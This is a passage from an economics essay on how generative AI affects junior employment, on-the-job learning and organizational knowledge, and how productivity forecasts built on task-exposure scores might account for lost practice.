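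Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's causal effect. Their most specific evidence comes from records of how people use Claude. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly had the model do the task for them, but not where they mostly worked with it. A general downturn in office work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

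### Firms that adopted generative AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms instead of occupations, using résumés of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up about 4% of the firms and had 16% of the jobs.

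Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters by about 9% relative to the others within six quarters, while senior employment kept growing. Adopters hired fewer juniors, and the juniors they already had were less likely to leave. The 9% drop doesn't by itself mean a national loss of jobs, because other firms could make up for it by employing less than 2% more juniors, if juniors are spread across firms like other workers.

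Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to match job advertisements to O\*NET tasks. After 2023, adopters increasingly dropped AI-exposed tasks from their advertisements for juniors, but not from those for seniors. Senior tasks didn't measurably replace them in junior jobs. The advertisements therefore give little sign that firms use the freed time to involve juniors in senior work, though what juniors do once hired may differ from what employers advertise.

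The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, which is early for a new technology to replace many people. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon. If those firms expected too much, the drop may be temporary. Their explanation would also mean that firms gave up training places before automation had saved them any money.

Adopters differ from other firms in size and in other ways that could bias the estimate. The parallel trends before 2023 reduce this concern, as does a test in which juniors at adopting firms reacted to interest-rate surprises no differently from juniors at other firms. Some firms use AI without advertising for an integrator, which probably makes the estimate too small.

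### White-collar jobs that employers never filled

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. It estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the growth trend of 2005 to 2019 would predict (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to firms not hiring people, rather than to layoffs.

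The estimated number of missing jobs depends heavily on the assumed growth trend. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, an earlier estimate by Levanon, the institute's chief economist, extended the 2015 to 2019 growth rate of 1.9% a year and found about twice as many missing jobs as the November report. Over seven years, a trend of 1.9% a year ends about 4% higher than a trend of 1.3%, a difference nearly as large as the November report's whole shortfall of about 4.5%. The two estimates may also count somewhat different jobs. White-collar growth may have been due to slow down anyway.

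In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the wider economy barely changed. The researchers warn that young workers could miss the experience they need to advance, but they also say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

### A decline that started before ChatGPT

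Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that AI did not cause at least the start of the decline. They used monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk that workers in 22 broad occupation groups would claim benefits. The risk in AI-exposed occupations started rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and leveled off afterward.

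The Federal Reserve also began raising interest rates in March 2022. Postings for software developers peaked that year and then fell, as firms corrected the heavy hiring of the pandemic. A tax change the same year made firms spread their deductions for developers' salaries over five years. In Frank and colleagues' analysis, the period after ChatGPT seemed to matter a great deal, but it explained almost nothing more once they let the effect of exposure vary with the interest rate.

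However, unemployment claims are a poor way to detect a hiring freeze, because graduates who never got a job usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues also examined more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. These graduates were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests that the job market was bad for graduates regardless of AI's effect.

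Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed occupations were already losing ground before November 2022. Young people's employment in those occupations boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, and has since lost about 30. Around 13 of those 30 points only reversed the pandemic gain, mostly by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, and the gap kept widening while interest rates stabilized and then fell. The LinkedIn data end in December 2024 and the unemployment records in October 2025, so they cover less of this later period.

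The two teams also tested interest rates differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a measure of how each occupation responded to rate changes before 2020, which they admit may fit office work badly. Frank and colleagues used the rate itself, which was high during most of the years when AI was spreading, so their test can easily confuse the effects of the two. AI probably had little to do with the earlier decline, but it is a plausible cause of what has happened to young workers since, alongside remote work and pandemic schooling.

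Frank and colleagues also cite researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who found that postings for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations fell at similar rates. If the technology mainly replaced beginners, we would expect junior postings to fall faster.

In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to administrative records. Their early results put the effects below 1%, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. Frank and colleagues report that in a second round, almost everyone used chatbots in workplaces that supported them, but there was still no measurable effect on earnings. These results conflict less with the American hiring studies than they seem to, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little change in pay, and workers who already have jobs can do fine while their firm stops hiring.

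In Frank and colleagues' study, graduates whose courses had covered more AI-exposed skills found their first jobs faster after ChatGPT's release than other graduates did. If employers value practice in writing and coding even where AI does much of both, that practice may help with the rest of the job. The differences are small, though, and students choose their own courses, so the coursework may not be the cause.

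### Sorting jobs by the scores in dispute

Brynjolfsson et al. and Frank et al. sort occupations using the 2023 task labels. Hosseini and Lichtinger need the labels only to determine which jobs shrank most inside adopting firms. The labels don't account for learning, so a study that relies on them can't easily show whether this omission matters.

Suppose AI can do only a tenth of an occupation's tasks, but newcomers learn most of the job from that tenth. These studies would put the occupation in the least exposed group, which they use as a baseline. If its firms stop hiring beginners, the baseline gets worse, and the measured gap between it and the more exposed occupations shrinks. The estimates would then miss harm in the occupations where critics of task scores expect the largest errors.

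The scores may also measure something broader than AI. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, found that across 773 occupations the 2023 GPT-4 scores correlate at 0.70 with an index of cognitive ability and at −0.83 with one of manual ability. Highly exposed jobs are mostly desk jobs, so anything that hurts desk work will look like an effect of AI. Webb's patent-based scores, which Asriyan and colleagues used for their industry test, are almost uncorrelated with the 2023 scores. Their finding about junior-biased industries is therefore more independent of the 2023 scores, but it concerns robots and older software.

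Measures of actual AI use reduce this problem because they don't depend on raters' guesses about what a model could do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results from records of Claude use. But those records still link each conversation to separate O\*NET tasks, so they also leave out what people learn about one task by doing another.

### What would show a loss of skill

Payroll records can show whether a 24-year-old has a job, but not whether they will notice a dangerous contract clause at 34. To find that out, researchers would need to follow people who started similar jobs at firms that did and didn't automate junior work, then compare their skills once they reach senior posts. They could count how many planted errors each person catches in a contract, or compare patients' outcomes, as Kc and Staats did for heart surgeons.

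Comparing seniors' average skill before and after automation wouldn't be enough, because a firm that hires fewer juniors can be choosier. Suppose a firm used to hire ten juniors a year, whose skill as seniors would range evenly from 55 to 100, with an average of 77.5. It now hires only the best five, who would have averaged 90, but each loses five points from lack of practice. The average still rises to 85, even though everyone the firm hired is less skilled than they would have been. Researchers would have to compare people who started with similar ability, and also follow the five whom the firm turned away.

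Promotions give an earlier but ambiguous signal. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that juniors at adopting firms became slightly more likely to be promoted. These juniors may be learning faster, or the firms may be choosing better people, or promoting early because they have fewer juniors to choose from.

AI adoption took off in 2023, and someone who started work then might reach a senior post around 2033. Testing juniors without AI could show a skill gap sooner, though a gap at 25 may close by 35. Data from surgery could be used now to test whether missing practice early in a career does lasting harm. Beane (2018) noted that some specialties had already used robots widely for more than a decade, and residents from those years now run their own operations. Their patients' results could be compared with those of patients whose surgeons trained where robots arrived later.

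## Knowledge that belongs to the organization

A firm that automates junior work could lose knowledge even if the people it hires afterward are as skilled as earlier recruits. Somebody has to know which colleague understands the old pricing system, why a payment to a new bank account needs two signatures, and which supplier's deliveries keep coming up short. This knowledge of how an organization works is called institutional knowledge, and it is held in the organization's people, routines and records. AI researchers who build tools for companies often call it organizational memory, which *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (2026) defines as the information an organization retains from its past and uses in present decisions.

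Unlike a worker's skill, organizational knowledge can stay with a firm when the person who acquired it leaves. A good bookkeeper who changes employers is still a good bookkeeper, but doesn't know why the new firm pays one supplier early. The firm keeps that knowledge if the previous bookkeeper left a note or a colleague remembers the reason.

A learning spillover stays within one worker. Institutional knowledge allows worker A's practice at task $i$ to make worker B more productive at task $j$:

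$$\frac{\partial a_j^{B}}{\partial h_i^{A}} > 0$$

A and B may have different occupations, so even an exposure score that accounted for all the learning within each occupation would miss this effect.

### A clerk and some short deliveries

Suppose the contracts assistant's firm buys cement at $400 a pallet. When the firm signed the contract, a pallet held 50 bags. Software compares every invoice with the order and the yard's delivery note, pays the invoices that match, and sends the rest to a clerk.

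One month the supplier invoices for ten pallets, or $4,000. The software lists 500 bags as due, but the yard has counted 400. The clerk assumes that the driver left some behind, deducts $800 and moves on. The same thing happens three more times before the clerk calls the yard, and the foreman explains that the supplier switched to 40-bag pallets in the spring. The clerk tells the contracts assistant, who finds that the invoices were correct because the contract sets a price per pallet without saying how many bags a pallet holds. The assistant renegotiates a price per bag and checks the firm's other contracts for the same gap.

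A database might list the clerk's task as "resolve invoice discrepancies". An AI system that deducted $800 in two seconds each time would do that task as well as the clerk did on the first three invoices, but the contract would stay wrong. The clerk noticed the problem while handling the fourth of these seemingly routine discrepancies, and purchasing benefited.

The technology company TinyFish makes the general argument in its own magazine that institutions found out what their formal processes missed because junior staff handled exceptions, made recoverable mistakes and passed odd cases upward. It cites figures on the fall in junior hiring, but none on how many faults junior staff used to find or what finding them was worth. The argument is plausible, but nobody in this literature has measured it. The clerk might also never have noticed the pattern. If four clerks had each handled one of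 the cement invoices, each would have seen only one short delivery.

### Factories that lost experience

Economists have measured something broader, which is whether a whole organization gets worse at its work after it slows down or stops. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied the American yards that built Liberty ships, cargo ships of a standard design, during the Second World War. They let a yard's experience $E$ wear away over time:

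$$E_t = \delta E_{t-1} + q_{t-1}$$

Here $q$ is the number of ships finished in a month and $\delta$ is the share of experience that survives to the next month. If $\delta$ is 1, every ship ever built counts in full, as on Wright's curve. One of their main estimates put $\delta$ at about 0.75, which would leave only 3% of a yard's experience after a year without production.

In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) applied the same equation to the L-1011, an airliner that Lockheed built from 1970 to 1984. Lockheed made 250 of them, between 4 and 42 a year. By the 112th plane, the labor needed per plane had fallen to about a sixth of what the first one took. Then it rose again, which can't happen if experience only accumulates. A strike, the cost of changing the production rate and the price of inputs did not explain the rise.

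Benkard estimated $\delta$ at 0.96 a month, so 61% of the firm's experience at the start of a year remained at the end. Each doubling of experience cut labor by 35% to 40%. At those rates, a year without production would raise the labor needed for the next plane by about 36% to 43%. Experience also carried over only partly between similar products. Lockheed introduced a version with a shorter fuselage in 1978, and Benkard estimated that only about 70% of its production tasks overlapped with those for the older models.

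A firm can lose knowledge without any worker forgetting anything. Lockheed's contract with its union let senior workers move into better jobs when a place opened and displace junior colleagues when the firm cut staff. One opening could move as many as ten people into work they had to learn. Benkard names this turnover as a likely cause of the loss but says the data can't separate what individuals forgot from what the firm lost when people moved.

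Other economists doubt that organizations forget much. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a study of strikes on the production lines of two airliners, the L-1011 and the MD-80. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to their usual level. The economists concluded that the strikers had lost a little practice, while the supervisors who kept the lines going had preserved the organization's knowledge. This is weaker evidence against Benkard than it seems, because the 1977 L-1011 strike lasted three months, and at Benkard's rate of forgetting a three-month stop would raise the labor required by only 8% or 9%.

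The shipyard result is more doubtful. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Thompson rebuilt the data from the National Archives and found much less forgetting, possibly none. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997), Thompson had linked much of one large yard's productivity gain to extra machinery and to lower ship quality, which made dangerous fractures more likely. If a yard's records overstate how much it learned, estimates of forgetting based on them are also less reliable.

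So Benkard's 0.96 is the better number, but it comes from a single aircraft program whose output fell. An office that automates its invoices still processes them, so it loses its workers' experience but keeps the flow of work. The strike study suggests that a few people who stay close to the work can preserve a lot of knowledge, at least for some months.

### Surgeons whose results depend on the hospital

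Some of what a person knows is useful in only one organization. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital over the same period. A surgeon's patients at a hospital were less likely to die when the surgeon had recently done more operations there. More operations at other hospitals made no significant difference.

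If practice had improved only the surgeon's own skill, it would have helped at every hospital. Huckman and Pisano found tentative evidence that surgeons benefit from getting to know a particular hospital's people and equipment. Kc and Staats's finding that surgeons with more beating-heart experience from other hospitals did worse also supports this.

This matters to a firm that plans to stop training juniors and hire experienced people from its rivals. The surgeons' results suggest that the new hires would perform worse than their records imply, because part of their past performance depended on the place they left. A firm also loses knowledge when the person who holds it leaves, unless colleagues share it. Neither study involved automation, and an operating room depends on close teamwork more than an accounts office does.

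### When good advice erodes a shared stock

Employees also draw on knowledge that no employer owns. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) present a model in which accurate AI advice can deplete such knowledge. Each person in the model needs general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of their own situation, which is useless without the general kind. For example, a doctor who records a patient's symptoms perfectly still has to understand the disease.

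People learn about their own situation through effort, and that effort also adds a little to what everyone knows. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working system. Explaining the bug publicly would help many other engineers but bring its author almost nothing, so people ignore the benefit to others when deciding how hard to try. When AI offers advice about each person's own case, people sensibly make less effort, and the community gains less new general knowledge.

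Let $X_t$ be the stock of general knowledge and $L_t$ the learning that everyone adds in period $t$. The world keeps changing, at a rate $\Sigma^2$, so old knowledge loses value:

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + L_t} + \Sigma^2$$

A smaller stock makes effort less worthwhile, since knowing your own case helps only if you also understand the general problem. Whether the stock keeps shrinking until it reaches zero depends on the elasticity of effort $\varepsilon$, roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the payoff to learning falls by 1%. The critical value is 4. When the stock $X$ is small, the chance of getting the general part of a problem right is proportional to $\sqrt{X}$, so effort is proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$. The learning needed to keep up with a changing world is proportional to $X^2$. If $\varepsilon$ is above 4, effort therefore shrinks faster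 than the learning needed, and a small stock falls to zero.

With an elasticity below 4, better AI still lowers the long-run stock of general knowledge, but a community that starts with any settles at a positive level. With an elasticity above 4, the outcome depends on how accurate the AI is. Below an accuracy threshold, a community with a large initial stock keeps most of it, while one with a small stock loses everything. Above the threshold, every community loses everything.

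A simplified version illustrates the difference. It sets $\Sigma^2 = 1$, so that $X$ lies between 0 and 1, and assumes that people's effort responds only to the stock and to the payoff AI leaves them. The stock then holds steady when $L = X^2/(1-X)$. Without AI, the stock settles at 0.45 in both of the invented communities below.

| Fall in the payoff to learning | Long-run stock, elasticity 2 | Long-run stock, elasticity 5 |
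|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4% | 0.43 | 0, with half gone after about 60 periods |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0, with half gone within 3 periods |

A 4% fall hardly matters to the first community but eventually destroys the second one's knowledge. The second would see little sign of this for a long time, particularly because the AI's advice would be improving everyone's decisions meanwhile. Acemoglu and colleagues show that long-run welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls, and they consider deliberately limiting accuracy. More effective pooling of what people learn always helps.

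All of this is theory, and nobody has measured the elasticity. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) makes that objection and adds that the main model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model so that AI produces some, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but it can still shrink a great deal. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out overlapping generations, in which older people pass on what they know, and argues that including them would change the results on stability.

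The critique also cites the most relevant measurement, a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. This decline fits the model's first step. But fewer posts don't necessarily mean less knowledge, because many questions repeat earlier ones, and the community loses nothing when an AI system answers those.

The model describes communities. Unlike a community, a firm can pay a clerk to report a discovery that helps purchasing, because the firm gains from it. That works only if managers know such discoveries are worth paying for and can tell when someone has made one.

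### Support agents who kept their gains when the AI failed

AI can also add to what an organization's people know. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024; a version appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines, answering technical questions from small American firms in chats that lasted about 40 minutes. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early LLM, suggested replies and linked to internal documents. Its developer trained it on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. Agents could edit or ignore any suggestion, and they followed 38% on average.

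The company introduced the assistant agent by agent, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, which let the economists compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the rate for the most skilled hardly changed. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. Before the assistant, managers coached agents once a week on a handful of chats, and often could only tell them which of their performance numbers were too low.

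These gains do not seem to have come from the tool alone. Technical faults sometimes took it offline for minutes or hours, and during large outages agents' chats were still about 15% to 25% shorter than their own chats before they had the assistant, or 6 to 11 minutes off an average of 43. Agents were barely faster during outages after one month of using it, but clearly faster after three. Only those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start showed this gain. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond infer that these agents learned by trying unfamiliar replies and seeing how customers reacted.

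The outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have brought different problems on those days. The economists could measure only how long the chats lasted, and a quick chat can leave a problem unsolved. Agents also chose how closely to follow the assistant, so keen learners may have followed it more. Still, the result comes from several months in a real workplace and is evidence against a loss of skill. A randomized experiment at Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), supports the other half of the finding. Agents with an AI assistant finished chats faster and earned better ratings, and weaker agents' ratings improved most.

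The support agents still read each problem, chose a reply and saw the result, and the assistant gave them more to learn from. A firm that let the AI answer customers by itself would have no agents to teach. The study therefore shows that augmentation can spread knowledge through an organization, but it doesn't test the effect of automation on that knowledge. The same distinction between augmentation and automation applies to Shen and Tamkin's programmers, some of whom asked for explanations while others had the assistant write everything.

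The assistant helped most with fairly uncommon problems. It shortened chats by about 10% on the most common topics, such as payroll and account access, and by about 14% on topics between the 75th and 90th percentile of rarity. A single agent sees these less common problems too rarely to get good at them, but the company as a whole has seen them many times. The gain was smaller on the rarest topics, and the assistant made no suggestions where it had too little data.

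This arrangement has a weak point that resembles the mechanism in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model. The best agents came to rely on the assistant as readily as everyone else, even though their own resolution rates and customer ratings slipped slightly. Later versions were trained on their chats, so if these agents stop inventing better answers, the assistant will have nothing better to pass on and later versions could get worse. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found no sign of such a decline, since people who received a newer version gained as much in their first month as people who received an older one.

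### What records can hold

The support company could capture its best agents' methods because they did nearly all of their work in writing, and every question, reply and outcome was already in a database. By contrast, the clerk's call to the yard left no record except a corrected contract.

Several research groups are building systems that let AI agents consult a company's records. In *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026), researchers extracted small pieces of procedure from company documents, had people review them, and let agents look them up while working. In a small purchasing trial, the agents followed company policy more closely. The researchers say they still need to test the system in larger settings and use sources other than PDF files, and that companies must decide who keeps the procedures up to date. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows*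 (2026) proposes using the diagrams and descriptions of business processes that many large firms already keep, including outdated ones that still explain a current practice.

An organization's rules are easier to retrieve than the reasons for them. *Mem++* (2026) reports that memory systems designed for chatbots do much worse on questions about an organization, where several people have written about the same matter, a later memo contradicts an earlier one, or the answer depends on a chain of justifications. These systems tend to reduce a memo to a fact, such as "payments to new accounts need two signatures". Someone who later wants to speed up payments may then drop the rule without knowing that it followed a fraud. The paper proposes keeping every document whole and deciding what matters only when somebody asks a question.

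It may also matter which model stores a firm's knowledge. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a separate theoretical paper, shows that systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve what a group learns, and that replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. If this result carries over to companies, a firm's records are more useful for training its own system than as a small part of a general model's training data.

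All of this concerns knowledge that somebody has already written down. The first thing to notice about the cement invoices was that the same mismatch kept recurring, and software is better than people at noticing that. It could process every invoice, including those that four clerks would have handled separately, and flag a supplier after the second short delivery. A firm could set up such a count in an afternoon, with or without AI. Automation probably improves on the clerk for recurring exceptions of a kind that someone thought to count.

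The log would not reveal the cause. It would show four short deliveries, because the clerk first classified them that way, and an AI system that closed each case with a deduction would record the same thing. To find the cause, the system would have to check that explanation with someone outside the accounts office, even though it fits every entry. Current agents can send messages, so a firm could let one contact the yard. No study described here tests how often agents would do this unprompted, or how often clerks do.

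The foreman knew the answer because people in the yard unloaded the pallets and counted the bags. If scanners did the counting, they would log 40 bags a pallet from the first delivery, but the purchasing software would keep using 50 until a person or program compared the two figures.

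## How estimates could take learning into account

A software company deciding which tool to build next can use exposure scores as they are, because it only needs to know which tasks an LLM could speed up. A finance ministry estimating how much AI will add to output in ten years has to convert the scores into savings and then add those up, and learning spillovers between tasks complicate the addition.

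### From task scores to a productivity forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025; first circulated in 2024), estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. If AI works by making separate tasks cheaper, Hulten's theorem implies that TFP rises by the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving.

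Acemoglu took the share from the 2023 task labels. Weighted by wages, about 19.9% of US tasks were exposed, and Acemoglu assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, a figure borrowed from a study of computer vision. Experiments suggested that AI cuts the labor cost of a task by 27% on average. Labor is a little over half of what these tasks cost, so the total cost falls by 14.4%:

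$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

That is a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In June 2026 he still expected a gain of roughly 0.55% over the next decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*).

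Other forecasters use the same formula with different inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) starts from Acemoglu's two factors, the share of activity affected and the cost saving. A personal blog, *AI Economics* (2026), compares Acemoglu's figure of about 0.06 percentage points a year with the 0.7 to 1.8 points that follow from Anthropic's numbers and attributes the whole gap to the assumed saving per task.

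Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic's research institute, set out three scenarios for 2030 and attach no probabilities to them. They measure savings in logarithms, so that 0.30 means a cost reduction of about 26% and 0.80 one of about 55%. Their first-order formula multiplies four numbers:

| Scenario for 2030 | Share of tasks AI affects | Share of those tasks' instances done with AI | Saving on each instance (log) | Labor's share of income | Gain in TFP |
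|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.7% |
| Substantial | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 3.2% |
| Extreme | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 14.4% |

The modest scenario nearly reproduces Acemoglu's result from four years earlier. The formula is an approximation that gets less accurate as the changes get larger. For the substantial scenario, the exact answer is 2.9%. GDP rises by 1.6%, 8.3% and 32% in the three scenarios, which is more than TFP rises, because firms also add capital.

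We can't yet tell from measured productivity which inputs are right. Fortune (2026) reports economist Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. The extra growth is many times what Acemoglu's formula gives for a year, but productivity changes for many reasons, and a good first year would be little evidence about skills that take ten years to decline.

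### Where the sum goes wrong

Every forecast in the table multiplies a saving by the tasks it applies to and holds the cost of all other tasks fixed. With learning spillovers, automating some tasks can raise the cost of the others.

It doesn't have to rise by much. In Acemoglu's forecast, AI saves 27% on 4.6% of tasks. Suppose those tasks make up a share $k$ of the jobs they belong to. The gain disappears if the remaining tasks in the same jobs become more expensive by

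$$0.27 \times \frac{k}{1-k}$$

If AI takes over a tenth of each affected job, a 3% rise in the cost of the remaining work is enough to cancel a 27% saving on the automated tasks, but if it takes over half of each job, the rise would have to be 27%. The savings from the same total exposure are therefore much easier to cancel when the exposure is spread thinly across jobs. In the five-task job, where each lost task cut productivity at the others by ten points, giving up one task made the rest about 11% more expensive, which a 27% saving on that task would not have covered.

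That comparison is biased against the forecast, though, because the 27% comes from experiments in which people kept doing the task with AI's help. Someone who edits a draft still gets some practice, and the customer-support agents seem to have learned from their assistant. Full automation saves far more than 27% but also removes all the practice. An estimate should therefore use the saving and the loss of practice from the same way of working. Combining the small saving from augmentation with the large loss of practice from automation would exaggerate the problem, while assuming the large saving and no loss would understate it.

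Some experiments also include part of the spillover already. The support agents' 15% gain was in problems resolved per hour, which covers the whole chat, so the gain would have been smaller if suggested replies had made agents worse at diagnosing faults. An experiment that times one writing exercise can't measure effects on other tasks, and a saving estimated from a single chatbot conversation has the same limit.

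Hulten's theorem can account for learning. For small changes, it holds for any constant-returns technology in an efficient economy, as Korinek and colleagues note. Suppose an hour of the contracts assistant's drafting costs the firm $40 and produces drafts worth $30 and better inspections worth $10. An AI system that drafts for free saves the firm $40 in wages but loses it the $10 of better inspections, for a gain of $30. The theorem gives this answer if we weight drafting by the value of the drafts. Exposure-based forecasts instead weight it by wages, which include what the firm pays for practice.

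The theorem's efficiency condition is more doubtful. In Afrouzi and colleagues' model, firms ignore much of what their workers learn, so the $10 doesn't affect anyone's decision. The share of tasks automated and how fast people learn also determine each other in that model. A forecaster who adjusts the savings once, using today's skills, would still miss the further automation that follows when labor becomes less skilled.

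### What low use might already reflect

Estimates could partly account for learning by drawing on data about what people actually use AI for. If workers keep some automatable tasks for the practice, as Trammell argues, the tasks they hand over to AI are the ones with small spillovers, so usage data already reflect some of the effect of learning.

Handa and colleagues at Anthropic built the first large measure of this kind in 2025, using software that assigns each anonymized conversation with Claude to the nearest O\*NET task. In a 2026 report for Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory turned the data into a score for occupations, which they call observed exposure. A task counts only if it has at least 100 observations in work-related use and is feasible for an LLM according to the 2023 labels. Fully automated use gets a weight of one, and use in which a person works with the model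 gets a half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

In computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 scores put 94% of tasks within reach of an LLM, but observed exposure covers 33%. Computer programmers score 75% on observed exposure, and 30% of American workers score zero. Part of the gap between the two measures comes from how observed exposure weights tasks, since a task that everybody did with Claude's help but nobody handed over to it would count only half. Most of the gap must come from tasks that people rarely bring to Claude. Mouchel and colleagues found that only 7.6% of the tasks they could match scored above zero.

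Massenkoff and McCrory mention several reasons for low AI use, including limits of the models, legal constraints, missing software and the need for people to verify the work. Staying skilled isn't one of them. For example, they never saw Claude authorize a drug refill, though the 2023 labels rate that task as fully exposed. Pharmacists presumably do it by hand because of the law, rather than to stay in practice. In the chain model of Demirer and colleagues, use can also be low because a task sits between steps that people still do.

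Researchers could use successive releases of the usage data to test whether people keep doing some tasks themselves for practice. If they do, then among tasks that the 2023 labels rate as equally feasible, people should use AI less for those that resemble work AI can't do than for those that resemble nothing else in the job. The contracts assistant, for example, would keep checking contracts by hand for longer than searching the archive. If AI later became able to do the inspections too, the assistant would no longer need the practice, and AI use for checking contracts should jump. The first pattern would also appear if people avoid AI for work that is close to something it does badly.

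Observed exposure is also related to projected job growth, unlike the 2023 scores. For each ten-point increase in observed exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection of an occupation's growth to 2034 is 0.6 points lower. This makes observed exposure a somewhat better guide to which jobs will shrink, but it doesn't measure skills.

Even if every worker weighed the value of practice sensibly, current AI use could reflect only the losses that workers notice and have a reason to care about, which exclude a loss that appears ten years later at another firm. Heavy use in junior work is therefore not evidence that slow spillovers are small, because people would use AI heavily whether those spillovers were large or zero.

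The distinction between automated and assisted use could still help estimates account for learning. Counting assisted use as half of automated use is reasonable for estimating displacement. For estimating learning, assisted use may need the opposite sign from automated use, since some people who asked an assistant for explanations learned as much as those without one. The same records could support a separate score for lost practice, with weights chosen for that purpose.

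### The people missing from the logs

A measure built from one company's conversations also depends on who the company's customers are. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) found that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations on Claude's consumer service and 52% of its enterprise traffic, but only 3.4% of American jobs. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations.

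To see how much this matters, they rebuilt observed exposure ten times, using conversation shares from several releases of the Claude data and from Microsoft's Copilot, and kept everything else the same. Each time, they estimated how employment had changed in more exposed occupations since 2022. The estimates varied in size by a factor of 1.9, and their sign differed between Claude's consumer and enterprise data. The earliest consumer release implied that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered employment by 0.12 percentage points, and the latest implied 0.22.

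Yin and Ogut's remedy is to reweight the conversations so that each occupation counts in proportion to its share of the workforce. This shrank the estimated effect on employment by 93% for the Claude-based score, making it indistinguishable from zero, and by 42% for Copilot, whose users look more like the workforce. In their example of an imaginary $10 billion retraining fund, allocating the money by the unadjusted scores would send 39% of it to occupations that aren't exposed according to the reweighted scores.

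Reweighting corrects the mix of occupations in the data, but not the mix of workers within each occupation. A lawyer who won't use Claude because she wants to stay sharp at reading contracts doesn't appear in its logs, while a colleague who uses it for everything appears hundreds of times. If people refuse to use Claude so that they keep practicing, the logs omit the workers whose choices would reveal a spillover and overrepresent those who expected to lose the least skill by using it.

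Surveys of both users and nonusers would be better, but they are too small to give reliable rates for detailed occupations and record less about individual tasks. Yin and Ogut say that no representative source currently links workers' time to the O\*NET tasks that the usage measures rely on. Any correction for learning also needs that link, because estimating lost practice requires knowing how much people practiced.

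### Scoring tasks on tacit knowledge

Another approach is to add tacit knowledge, which O\*NET's descriptions capture poorly, to the scoring itself. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had language models score about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on four properties:

- how much people differ in their ability to do the task
- how much tacit knowledge it takes
- how much digital data exists to train a machine on it
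- how far the human brain has an advantage through its structure, as it does in seeing and moving

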